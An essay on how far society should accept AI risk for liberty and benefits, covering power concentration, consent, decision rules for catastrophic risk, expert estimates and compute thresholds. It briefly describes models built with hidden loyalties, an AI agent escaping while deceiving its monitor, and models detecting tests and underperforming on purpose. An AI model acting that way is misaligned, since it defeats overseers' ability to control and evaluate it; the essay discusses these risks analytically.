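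Suppose there is a 60% chance that a few companies will control AI simply because of what it costs, and that strict safety rules would raise this to 80%. Suppose also that half of the futures with few controllers end in domination. The chance of domination is then

without the rules: 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%

with the rules: 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The rules account for ten of the 40 percentage points, so blaming them for all 40 would exaggerate their effect fourfold. But ten points is a large increase in the chance of an outcome that is so bad and might be permanent, and anyone who takes small chances of losing control seriously should take this increase seriously too.

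**Domination by a few.** A few people or companies that control AI could use it to dominate others, because AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, whose refusal to cooperate has often stopped would-be dictators. Concentrated supply doesn't always bring such power, as the few companies that supply most of the world's aeroplanes don't rule anyone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways it could happen with AI. A leader could staff an army or a ministry with AI systems that obey only that leader, a developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that others rely on, or a small group could have sole use of AI that is good at weapons design or hacking.

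This is a plausible route to domination, and it makes the last step stronger than the analogy with aeroplanes suggests. But public access to chatbots would do little to block it, because a developer that built hidden loyalties into its models would benefit from having as many customers as possible. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for hidden loyalties, rules against AI systems that help with coups, and sharing powerful capabilities among several bodies that can check one another. These measures restrict the people who control AI and leave public access largely unchanged.

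### What hosted access leaves in place

If the danger is control of AI by a few companies, selling everyone a subscription does not remove it. Hosted access lets more people use AI, but the provider still controls the service and can raise the price. By Pettit's definition, the provider has some power to dominate its users, although the law limits that power, as does users' ability to switch to a competitor. These limits protect users better against a price rise than against a government order, which every provider in a country might have to obey.

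SiliconANGLE points out that Altman's own company, OpenAI, keeps its most powerful models closed, though it released two open-weight models in 2025. AI companies also have influence outside their products. Huxiu reports that a $25 million political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, caused an uproar inside the company, and that Altman no longer gives money to candidates. If every voter used ChatGPT and its owner helped choose the candidates, access to AI would be wide but power would still be concentrated.

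Open weights spread control further, as the signatories of July's open letter argued, but the largest models need hardware that few people own, and the public depends on a few companies choosing to keep publishing weights. Barak's hobbyists got their personal computers because the machines became small and cheap. So far, the best AI has become larger and more expensive, although the price of any fixed level of ability falls quickly.

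Premise 3 is therefore a sound argument against the single laboratory that Altman describes, because one unaccountable controller would itself be a grave danger. It is a weaker argument for what OpenAI mostly offers. Barak writes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", and he counts the AI itself as a party. Courts, elections and independent audits could help prevent a monopoly, and wide access is only a partial substitute for them.

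### What liberty permits

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic statement of how far liberty goes, argues that society may use force against a person only "to prevent harm to others", and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. This harm principle protects much of what people do with AI. For example, an adult may ask a chatbot for advice that a doctor would dislike.

The philosopher Kevin Mills takes a similar view of the limits that companies build into their products. In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails* (2024), he argues that developers should use such limits only to prevent accidental misuse and to stop people from violating the rights of others, as long as the means are proportionate. He writes that we have excellent reasons to accept some other misuse as a consequence of liberty. Altman's view is close to this, and it is a good argument against providers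 refusing lawful requests because they disapprove of them.

Under Mill's principle, no one has the liberty to commit scams or hacks, because they harm others. Mill also wrote that a "definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public is enough to take an act out of the province of liberty and into that of morality or law.

He even discussed a product with both good and bad uses. If people bought poison only to commit murder, Mill thought, society could rightly ban it, but people also buy it for innocent purposes, and a ban would stop those too. He proposed that sellers keep a register with the buyer's name and address, the amount and the stated purpose. Honest buyers would face only a slight inconvenience, and the police would know where to look if somebody died. A hosted AI service can keep a register of this sort. The publisher of an open-weight model can't, since copies pass from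 hand to hand. Mill's remedy would therefore suit hosted access well. For open weights, the choice is closer to the bare one he wanted to avoid, between banning a product and letting anyone have it unrecorded. (His register would also worry a modern reader who tells a chatbot things no Victorian told a chemist.)

Mill did not say how large a risk has to be before society may step in. Robert Nozick, who defended a state that does little more than protect people's rights, addressed this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nobody could drive if every action with some chance of harming another person violated that person's rights. But if people could impose any risk they liked as long as they paid for the damage afterwards, everyone would live in fear, and victims who died could not be compensated. Nozick admitted that it is hard to work out from a theory of rights where to draw the line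 between these extremes.

Nozick suggested that society may forbid some risky activities if it compensates the people whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. His example is a driver with epilepsy, who might never have caused an accident. Other people may keep this driver off the road for their own safety, but they should help pay for other transport. By the same reasoning, a society that keeps volunteer programmers away from a dangerous hacking model owes them something, perhaps supervised use of it or help in repairing their software. Nozick's reasoning also suggests that if the public is to put up with scams so that AI companies and their customers can prosper, those who benefit should pay the victims, which Altman's formula does not mention.

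### Whose liberty and whose safety

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, defended the idea of a trade-off between security and liberty in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about emergency powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They treat both as goods that people value. They argue that a well-run government will reach a point where it can't increase one without reducing the other, and that it should then choose the mixture that does most for people's welfare. They also doubt that governments usually panic in emergencies, or that emergency restrictions only ever increase. If they are right, we can learn less about AI from the McCarthy period than Barak supposes.

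In their argument, the trade-off exists only once a government has used up the measures that improve safety without reducing liberty, a condition people often overlook. AI policy is a long way from that point. For example, OpenAI could have run its hacking tests in 2026 with the monitoring and instructions it already used for ChatGPT, which would have made Hugging Face safer without taking any access away from the public. Anyone who describes every safety measure as a loss of liberty assumes that no such measures remain.

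The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised the image of a balance between liberty and security in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003). He argued that some liberties are rights, which are supposed to hold even when overriding them would be useful. He also pointed out that giving a government more power to protect people makes them less safe from the government, and that a restriction may comfort the public without stopping any attacks. His most useful point for AI is that a measure often takes liberty from one group to make another safer, even though people speak of "our" liberty and "our" safety.

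| Measure | Who loses some liberty | Who becomes safer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests for help with fraud | Fraudsters, and honest users whom the service refuses by mistake | The people fraudsters would have targeted |
| Identity checks for advanced hacking help | Anonymous users and volunteer programmers | Organisations with unrepaired software, and everyone who relies on them |
| Withholding the weights of a model that could help start an epidemic | Researchers and companies that want to run it themselves | Everyone, including people who never use AI |
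| Stricter security for internal tests | Laboratories | Outsiders such as Hugging Face |

These losses are not equally serious. A fraudster has no claim to the liberty that the refusal takes away, while a volunteer who cannot check their own software has a reasonable complaint. Counting both simply as lost "liberty" hides this difference. Talk of what "the world" should accept likewise hides how unevenly the harm falls. When Altman asks the world to accept some major hacks, the patients whose hospital loses its computers suffer much more than the users who enjoy the benefits.

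People who distrust such trade-offs often quote Benjamin Franklin, who wrote that those who give up "essential Liberty, to purchase a little temporary Safety" deserve neither. The line comes from a letter he drafted for the Pennsylvania Assembly in November 1755. As Benjamin Wittes explains in *What Ben Franklin Really Said* (2011), the Assembly wanted to tax the lands of the Penn family, who owned the colony, to pay for defending its frontier against France and France's Native American allies. The governor, whom the family had appointed, kept vetoing the tax. The "essential Liberty" was the elected Assembly's power to govern, which it wanted to use to make people safer.

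So Franklin was not objecting to an overprotective state. A closer parallel with AI would be a legislature that wants to impose safety rules on a rich company, which offers to look after safety itself if the legislature leaves it alone. The parallel doesn't prove that the rules would be wise, but it makes Franklin's words a poor argument against them.

### Voluntary risk and consent

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr measured how much more risk people tolerate when they choose it. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with an estimate of the benefits for voluntary activities, like skiing and flying a private plane, and for largely imposed ones, like living with electric power. For similar benefits, people seemed to accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than imposed ones.

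Starr assumed that people accept the risks they live with, which is doubtful when they cannot refuse them. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). The participants thought many existing risks were too high. They wanted stricter standards for imposed risks, and also for unfamiliar risks and those people cannot control. The exact factor of a thousand doesn't matter much here. AI risks are new, hard to control and often imposed, so these findings all suggest that the public will want a strict standard.

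Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave their job chooses to take a risk. Nearly all the harms Altman listed, such as hacks and scams, can affect people who never agreed to the risk, including those who never use AI. The London patient who died after the cyberattack on Synnovis, a laboratory company, had not agreed to such a risk.

Ron DeSantis objected to this lack of consent in his October reply. Sunil quotes his objection to "a handful of tech oligarchs" making the decision for everybody. DeSantis also said of Altman, "I didn't think he got elected to make that decision for us", according to International Business Times' *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI* (2026). The philosopher Émile Torres had made a broader form of the complaint a month earlier in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), which accuses AI companies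 of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent while claiming to respect democracy.

Altman could answer that any policy imposes something on people who did not agree to it. A ban would deprive the tenant of legal advice and the volunteer of tools, and nobody would ask them individually either. That is true, and it is why societies settle such questions through institutions with the authority to decide, but it doesn't give a company that authority. *Our principles* concedes this by calling for democratic processes to make the key decisions.

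Elected institutions have not always decided these questions, and when they leave them to one another, AI companies decide by default. Earlier in 2026, for example, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis failed to pass a state "bill of rights" for AI because leaders of the Florida House thought the matter belonged to the federal government.

Opinion polls give some idea of what the public would choose. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published in October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

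These answers make it hard to claim that Americans have accepted the present pace. They do not show that Americans want to lose access, since neither question covered access, and someone can want to keep ChatGPT but have its successors arrive more slowly. They also do not represent the many users in other countries. A fair test of the bounded-risk position would be to ask people how many more scams or hospital shutdowns they would accept for which benefits, and how sure they would need to be that a catastrophe had been ruled out.

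Using AI is not consent to its risks either. A person may use it every day because employers expect it, just as students stayed on TikTok because others did. Refusing alone would gain them nothing and leave them exposed to everyone else's AI. Choosing to use AI also doesn't give people a share in collective decisions about it. Hardly any of the more than one billion people who have chosen to use ChatGPT have had a say in what OpenAI builds next.

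### Loss of control as a loss of liberty

The risks that safety measures are meant to prevent also threaten liberty, so the choice is harder than one between AI authoritarianism and liberty. In November, TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reported two ways in which Altman thought AI could go badly wrong. One person, company or country might become far too powerful. Or people might, on purpose or by accident, "cede control of the future" to systems much more capable than themselves, and be unable to recover it.

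People under an AI system that they couldn't correct or shut down would lose both personal and political agency. They would have only the choices it left them, and their votes could change only what it allowed. By Pettit's definition they would be dominated even if the system treated them generously, for the same reason that Barak gives against a benevolent dictator. A gradual handover of control to AI could have the same result without any struggle.

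A measure that prevents a loss of control therefore protects liberty as well as safety, and the liberty it restricts has to be weighed against the liberty it saves. A temporary limit on publishing one model's weights takes a real freedom from the people who wanted them, but a loss of control could take nearly every freedom from everyone, including them. Altman's warning still applies to measures so sweeping that they would give some person the power to rule in order to keep an AI from gaining it.

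Mill held that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells themselves into slavery, even if they sign it freely, because the reason for respecting their choice is their liberty, and the contract would end it. "It is not freedom," he wrote, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." A society that allowed itself to lose control of AI to have more choice in the meantime would be giving up its liberty in much the same way, along with the liberty of people not yet born.

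## How to refuse a catastrophic risk

A contract of slavery is certain to take away a person's liberty, whereas advanced AI creates only a chance of such a loss. Under Premise 4 of the bounded-risk position, society should refuse catastrophic risks of this kind whatever the benefits. But society can't eliminate these risks entirely. Even if every government banned advanced AI, a laboratory might build it in secret, or thieves might run a stolen model. Refusing a catastrophic risk therefore has to mean keeping its probability low by some standard, and anyone who accepts Premise 4 needs a rule for setting that standard.

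Economists, safety regulators and philosophers have proposed four main kinds of rule. To compare them, suppose a government has three options for a powerful new model. One is a ban, which still carries some risk because somebody may break it. Benefits and losses are in arbitrary units.

| Option | Benefit | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value if the loss is 200 | If it is 1,000 | If it is 100,000 |
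|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 30 | 1% | 28 | 20 | −970 |
| Build after two years of safety work | 27 | 0.2% | 26.6 | 25 | −173 |
| Ban | 0 | 0.05% | −0.1 | −0.5 | −50 |

### Maximising expected value

The last three columns apply the rule that economists generally start from, which is to choose the option with the best average result:

expected value = benefit − (chance of catastrophe × loss)

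Under this rule, the government builds now if a catastrophe would cause a loss of 200 units, waits if the loss would be 1,000, and bans the model if it would be 100,000. Nobody knows the true loss, so critics object that the decision depends on an invented number. The rule lets a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe outweigh every benefit anyone could name if the loss is large enough, and it also permits a gamble that will probably kill everyone if the benefits are large enough.

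Defenders of the formula reply that people who refuse to use it still judge how bad a catastrophe would be, and that the formula only makes this judgement explicit. In this example, a government that prefers the ban to building after safety work is treating a catastrophe as at least 18,000 units bad, because 27 ÷ (0.2% − 0.05%) = 18,000.

A society also doesn't have to weigh good and bad outcomes equally. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for caution. People may dislike not knowing the odds, or they may care more about bad outcomes even when they know the odds, like someone who prefers a certain £40 to a coin toss for £100. The paper argues that the second reason is the better basis for precaution, and that it can justify giving bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring other outcomes.

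### Setting a maximum probability

Safety regulators often set an upper limit on the risk itself. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. Risks in the lowest region are small enough for people to ignore in daily life. Those in the middle are tolerable if the operator keeps them as low as is reasonably practicable. Those in the highest are unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons.

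The top region begins at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker, and at 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk "in the wider interest of society". Actual risks are usually far lower. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, and in the late 1990s gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public each year.

Nuclear inspectors aim for an even lower risk, because one accident could harm many people. In the early 1990s, Britain's goal was no more than one large release of radioactivity in ten million years of a reactor's operation. Engineers test a design against such goals by multiplying failure rates. If the main water pumps fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed, both will fail about once in ten million years.

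A ceiling can produce odd results near the line. In the example, a government that sets its limit at 0.2% can build after safety work and gain 27 units, but at 0.19% it must give up all 27 to avoid a very small extra risk. HSE also acknowledges that fixed limits tend to make regulators plan for unrealistic worst cases, but it objects to relying on expected value alone because that puts no upper bound on risk. Its three regions are a reasonable compromise, with a ceiling for the worst risks and a comparison of costs and benefits for the rest.

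The greater difficulty with AI is that nobody can calculate the risk as engineers do for a reactor. They can multiply the failure probabilities of the pumps and the shutdown system because these normally fail for unrelated reasons. An AI agent that tries to escape may also try to deceive the system monitoring it, in which case the two failures would happen together. Developers also lack decades of records from similar machines.

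Some people have proposed numerical ceilings for AI anyway. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested as an example that no frontier company should run more than a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), calculates how such monthly risks accumulate. A steady 1% a month comes to about 11% a year, or about 1,100 times HSE's limit for the public. If five companies each used their full allowance, the yearly chance would be about 45%. If the group is right about the danger, its proposal would be a great improvement on an uncontrolled race, but few people would call it refusing the risk.

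### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a rule, the precautionary principle, for cases where nobody knows the probability of harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A strong version requires precautions against any serious hazard that is scientifically plausible.

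In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel presents the usual criticism of the principle as a dilemma. The weak version says that precautions don't require complete certainty, which is trivial because no reasonable person thinks they do. The strong version is incoherent because precautions can also be hazardous. It would forbid a government from publishing a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but also from withholding it, because researchers might have used the model to stop one.

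The first half of the criticism is hasty. July's open letter on open weights proposed waiting for harm to be demonstrated, but the weak version of the principle rules that out when the harm could be catastrophic. Steel makes this the most basic part of the principle, saying that governments should avoid decision rules that let uncertainty paralyse them.

Two writers have tried to keep the precautionary principle coherent by applying it only to catastrophes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He points out that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a huge but improbable catastrophe. Politicians also have a motive to delay, since they bear the burden of precautions now and others benefit much later.

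In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner defends a restricted form of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As Steel summarises it, the rule applies only when people know nothing about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe and requires very little sacrifice, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel objects that anyone would take such a precaution, so the rule doesn't help with hard choices. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, arguing that no single principle lies behind our precautionary intuitions and that a handful of separate practices capture them better.

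AI does not meet Gardiner's conditions, since no available precaution both requires little sacrifice and is certain to work. Unrestricted maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, doesn't give a government a reason to prefer any of the three options in the example either, because they all have the same worst outcome.

Steel's own solution is proportionality, which has two parts. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes this test. Under the version "prevent any plausible and irreversible catastrophe", a worldwide ban on AI might fail the consistency test if enforcing it needed an authority powerful enough to become a permanent tyranny. Safety tests before release pass easily, because they could not plausibly cause an irreversible catastrophe.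 Proportionality answers the charge of incoherence and takes account of Altman's fear of concentrated power. But a government would still have to decide how plausible a catastrophe must be before it acts, and how much to spend.

### Absolute priority for avoiding catastrophe

Taken literally, "whatever the benefits" in Premise 4 means that society should pick the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe and consider benefits only to break a tie. In the example, society would choose the ban, even if building after safety work carried a 0.0501% chance of catastrophe and would cure every disease.

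Hardly anyone lives by such a rule. Parents drive their children to the beach despite a small chance that a crash will kill the whole family. The rule can also require people to build the technology they fear. Suppose that pandemics and other dangers carry a 3% chance of extinction this century, and that AI would cut this to 1% but add a 1.5% risk of its own. The total would fall to about 2.5%, so under absolute priority, society would have to build the AI, even if it made everyone poorer.

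A defender of the rule can limit it to risks above a certain probability. The rule then becomes HSE's framework, which is the most workable reading of Premise 4. No benefit can justify a risk above that ceiling, and developers must keep reducing any risk below it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. But it is hard to see how anyone could set the ceiling without some idea of what the technology is worth.

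### The break-even risk

Under the expected-value rule, the highest acceptable risk follows from a short calculation. Let life be worth V0 to the people now alive if they do without the technology, V1 if they have it and survive, and 0 if it causes their extinction. Let p be the one-off chance of extinction. The gamble is worth taking if

(1 − p) × V1 ≥ V0, which means p ≤ 1 − V0/V1

If the technology makes life 50% better, V1 is 1.5 × V0 and the limit is 1 − 1/1.5, or one third. A society that reasoned this way would accept worse odds than those of a round of Russian roulette, where the chance of death is one in six.

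The calculation so far leaves out everyone who has not been born. Suppose that future generations are worth F, and that they come into being in either surviving world. Society now compares V0 + F with (1 − p) × (V1 + F), and the limit becomes

p ≤ (V1 − V0) / (V1 + F)

With V0 = 1, V1 = 1.5 and F = 100, this is 0.5/101.5, or about 0.5%. The gain is the same as before, but society now risks about a hundred times as much to get it.

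The result depends on each assumption. The formula sets the value of extinction at 0, but some catastrophes leave survivors. If people lost control of AI but went on living lives worth 0.5, the limit for a society that ignored future generations would rise from one third to one half. If their lives were so bad that they would rather not have been born, the limit would fall below one third. The formula also assumes that a world without the technology is safe. If that world had a 10% chance of extinction, the same society could accept a total risk of 40% with the technology.

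The most important assumption is that F has the same value in both worlds. If the technology also made future lives 10% better, the limit would rise from 0.5% to about 9%. Someone who expects AI to improve the next thousand years can therefore argue for accepting more risk for the sake of future generations. But the assumption is reasonable when the choice is between building now and building later, because the distant future gets the technology either way and delay harms the people alive in the meantime.

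### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) replaces these made-up values with standard economic ones. In the simpler of two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Jones calls the yearly risk "completely made up". The 10% growth rate is about five times the US rate over the past 150 years.

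Regulators' usual figures imply that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, another year of AI therefore costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and gains 10%, so it is worth having. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the cost then equals the gain. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost is already 12% in the first year, so society should never start.

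How long it takes to reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. Society would use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and each doubling of consumption halves the remaining distance to it. Society would then stop after four and a half years, when it was 57% richer and had accepted about a 4% chance of extinction.

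In the second model, society takes the whole risk at once, as in the break-even calculation. The highest risk of extinction that society should accept has the same form as in that calculation, one minus the ratio of the future's value without AI to its value with AI. The table gives this limit.

| What AI brings if humanity survives | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year instead of 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
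| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and lives twice as long | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

If wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk. With γ at 2, an average American today already has six-sevenths of the maximum wellbeing that consumption can provide. With the future discounted, as in the model, ordinary growth would supply half of the remaining seventh anyway, so AI adds only the other half, or about 7% of the maximum.

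In the model, the prospect of longer lives justifies accepting much more risk from AI than the prospect of greater wealth does. AI that halves the ordinary death rate and AI that might kill everyone both change people's chances of staying alive, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Anyone arguing for a large risk from AI should therefore base the case on curing disease rather than on making people richer.

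Jones also tried giving more weight to the distant future, and the result depended on whether people live longer. If they don't, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, as it does with a large F. If they do, it rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too.

These models leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which Jones notes might be the better choice. They also treat a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, because nobody would be left to recover, and they would set lower limits. For Premise 4, the main lesson is that this kind of reasoning gives no fixed ceiling on risk. Benefits always justify some risk, and a plausible change in one parameter can move the limit from 2% to 35%.

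### Spending to reduce the risk

Refusing a risk can also mean paying to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that society will develop AI and calculates how much it should spend on safety. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

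The main case starts with a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Even with such an expensive remedy, and no concern for future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If society also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of national income.

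Since nobody knows the true parameters, Jones ran the model ten million times with different ones. On average, the best policy was to spend 8.1% of national income on reducing the risk, and in about two-thirds of the runs the best policy was to spend at least 1%. In a third of the runs it was to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or spending reduced it too little. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of national income during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

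The exact percentages depend on guesses about what safety research can achieve, which no one has measured. Still, if a government says it refuses catastrophic risk, thinks the chance is anywhere near 1%, and believes money would help, a small safety budget contradicts its stated position. But the model also sets no upper limit on acceptable risk. A society that followed it would accept the remaining 0.67%, which HSE's framework might class as unacceptable whatever the benefits.

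### Accepting a small risk many times

A risk that looks acceptable once may not be acceptable as a habit. If society takes seventy independent risks of 1% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 50%

*Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) reports that, before New Orleans flooded in 2005, army engineers had put the chance of such a flood at 0.33% a year. That small annual chance comes to almost 10% over thirty years.

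The break-even rule offers no protection against this. Suppose that society meets ten technologies in turn, and that each makes life 50% better but carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. The rule permits all ten, although the chance that anyone survives them is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. Survivors would have lives about 58 times as good, so the expected value is the same as at the start. Life can't keep improving by 50% each time, and if wellbeing has a ceiling, each new technology adds less and the acceptable risk shrinks towards zero. But this protects a society only if it recalculates the limit for each technology.

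A safer method is to set a limit on the total risk first. To keep the combined chance of catastrophe from seventy decisions at 1%, society could accept only about a 1 in 7,000 chance from each. The same method would stop a regulator from approving many small marginal risks one by one.

The seventy risks may not be independent. If they all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether a standard training method makes AI obedient, then either the first model causes a catastrophe or none does, and the total risk stays at 1%. But in practice each generation of models is more capable than the last, so surviving the first ten is only weak evidence that the eleventh is safe.

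Monthly ceilings have a further weakness, which Gan explains by separating two sources of danger. The danger from having a given model in use grows every month. The danger from advancing to a stronger model depends on how far developers advance, not how fast. A company could meet a monthly ceiling by spreading the same advance over more months, but that would increase the first danger and leave the second unchanged. At 1% a month for 30 months, the total risk is about 26%.

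Slower development therefore reduces the total risk only if developers use the time to make AI safer. In one of Gan's scenarios, a company puts all the computing power it can spare into safety research before and during the development of stronger models. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%. This assumes that safety research works at least moderately well, and 8% is still far above any ceiling that a safety regulator has set for the public.

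### How far the experts differ

All these rules except absolute priority and the strictest forms of precaution need an estimate of the risk, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The 75% in Gan's scenario comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example of development at full speed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, gave an estimate of below 1% in 2023, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

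Larger groups give estimates in between. Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers about existential risk from AI. Jones reports that the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and the mean was above 10%. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament in which AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave 0.38%. The two groups had months to persuade each other, but their estimates moved very little.

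The estimates vary partly because the questions differed. The AI Futures Project's figure is for an irreversible loss of control if nobody slows down, whereas the tournament's is for extinction, whatever course the world takes. The tournament's forecasters made their estimates in 2022 and underestimated AI's progress. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. This is a reason to trust them less on AI, though it doesn't prove them wrong about extinction.

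If a government maximises expected value, a few pessimistic experts can determine its decision. Suppose nine equally credible experts put the risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 75%. The median is 1%, but the average, which the government would use, is 8.4%. At γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk for fast growth in Jones's model is 4.9%, so including the tenth estimate changes the decision from going ahead to stopping.

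Whether the risk falls below a fixed ceiling depends on who estimates it. The forecasters' 0.38% works out at about 0.005% a year, half of HSE's limit for the public. The specialists' 3% is about 0.04% a year, four times the limit. A regulator could require developers to show that the risk is below the ceiling. While experts disagree this much, no developer could do so, and the ceiling would amount to a ban.

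The precautionary principle depends less on the exact figure, because it requires only that a hazard be plausible. A survey median of 5% surely meets that condition, even if LeCun turns out to be right. But precautions should be proportionate, so the disagreement over the size of the risk still matters, since a 0.4% risk and a 75% risk call for very different precautions. Under absolute priority, society needs to know only which policy is safest, but experts disagree about that too, including over whether open weights help attackers or defenders more.

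Some precautions are worth taking whichever of these estimates is right. For instance, the monitoring that OpenAI left out of its 2026 hacking tests would have been sensible whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.4% or 75%. The estimates matter most for expensive decisions, such as whether to train the next model.

Someone who shares the forecasters' view would think OpenAI well below Altman's one-in-ten limit for this decade, but someone who shares the AI Futures Project's view might think the whole industry far above it. The AI Futures Project would have outside assessors estimate the risk, whereas Altman relied on OpenAI's own word.

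## Where rules draw the line between accepted and refused risks

No one can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so a rule that restricts only the most dangerous models has to use something easier to measure. Lawmakers and companies have tried the computing power used to train the model, its results on tests of dangerous abilities, how far it is behind the best models, and who uses it. Premise 5 holds that rules can separate accepted risks from refused ones by restricting only frontier models. Whether it is right depends on how closely these measures match the actual danger.

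### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For most language models, a rough estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each fragment of text, and D is the number of fragments it trains on. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ and California's law at 10²⁶, so Llama is above one and below the other.

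A developer can work out this number before training starts, and the model can't hide it. But some dangerous models need little compute to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which rivalled the leading closed models of late 2024, with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the European threshold. Distillation can reduce the compute needed further, because the developer of the original model has already done much of the work. A small model that only designs proteins might be very useful to a bioweapons maker while staying far below either threshold.

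A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the European threshold a few months later. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper and more companies train models above the threshold, it ends up covering many ordinary models as well as the few exceptional ones it was chosen to identify.

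### Capability, distance from the frontier and type of user

Regulators can instead test for a dangerous ability directly, for example by checking whether a model can break into a company's network without help. Such tests catch small models that are dangerous without restricting large ones that are harmless. However, showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack once in every 500 tries on average. A tester who allows five attempts has a 1% chance of seeing it succeed, but a criminal who makes 1,000 attempts has an 86% chance. A model may also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, or become dangerous only after somebody gives it better tools.

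The two measures work better together. Compute can decide which models need testing, and the test results can decide what happens to them.

Distance from the frontier is a relative measure. A regulator might restrict any model that matches the best three in the world, whatever those can do. The AI Act's definition is partly relative, because it covers models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced ones. The compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model is one of them. A relative rule never goes out of date and keeps attention on abilities that nobody has dealt with before. However, it stops covering a dangerous model as soon as better models appear, even though that model is still dangerous.

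Some rules restrict access by type of user instead of changing the model. A hospital's security team, for example, may get help with hacking that a stranger would not. This approach suits abilities that have both good and bad uses, but it works only while a provider runs the model, and it fails when a stranger poses as a hospital. It also does little to prevent loss of control, because a trusted customer can let an AI agent escape as easily as anyone else.

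### The law in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | What the main rules cover | What developers must do | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
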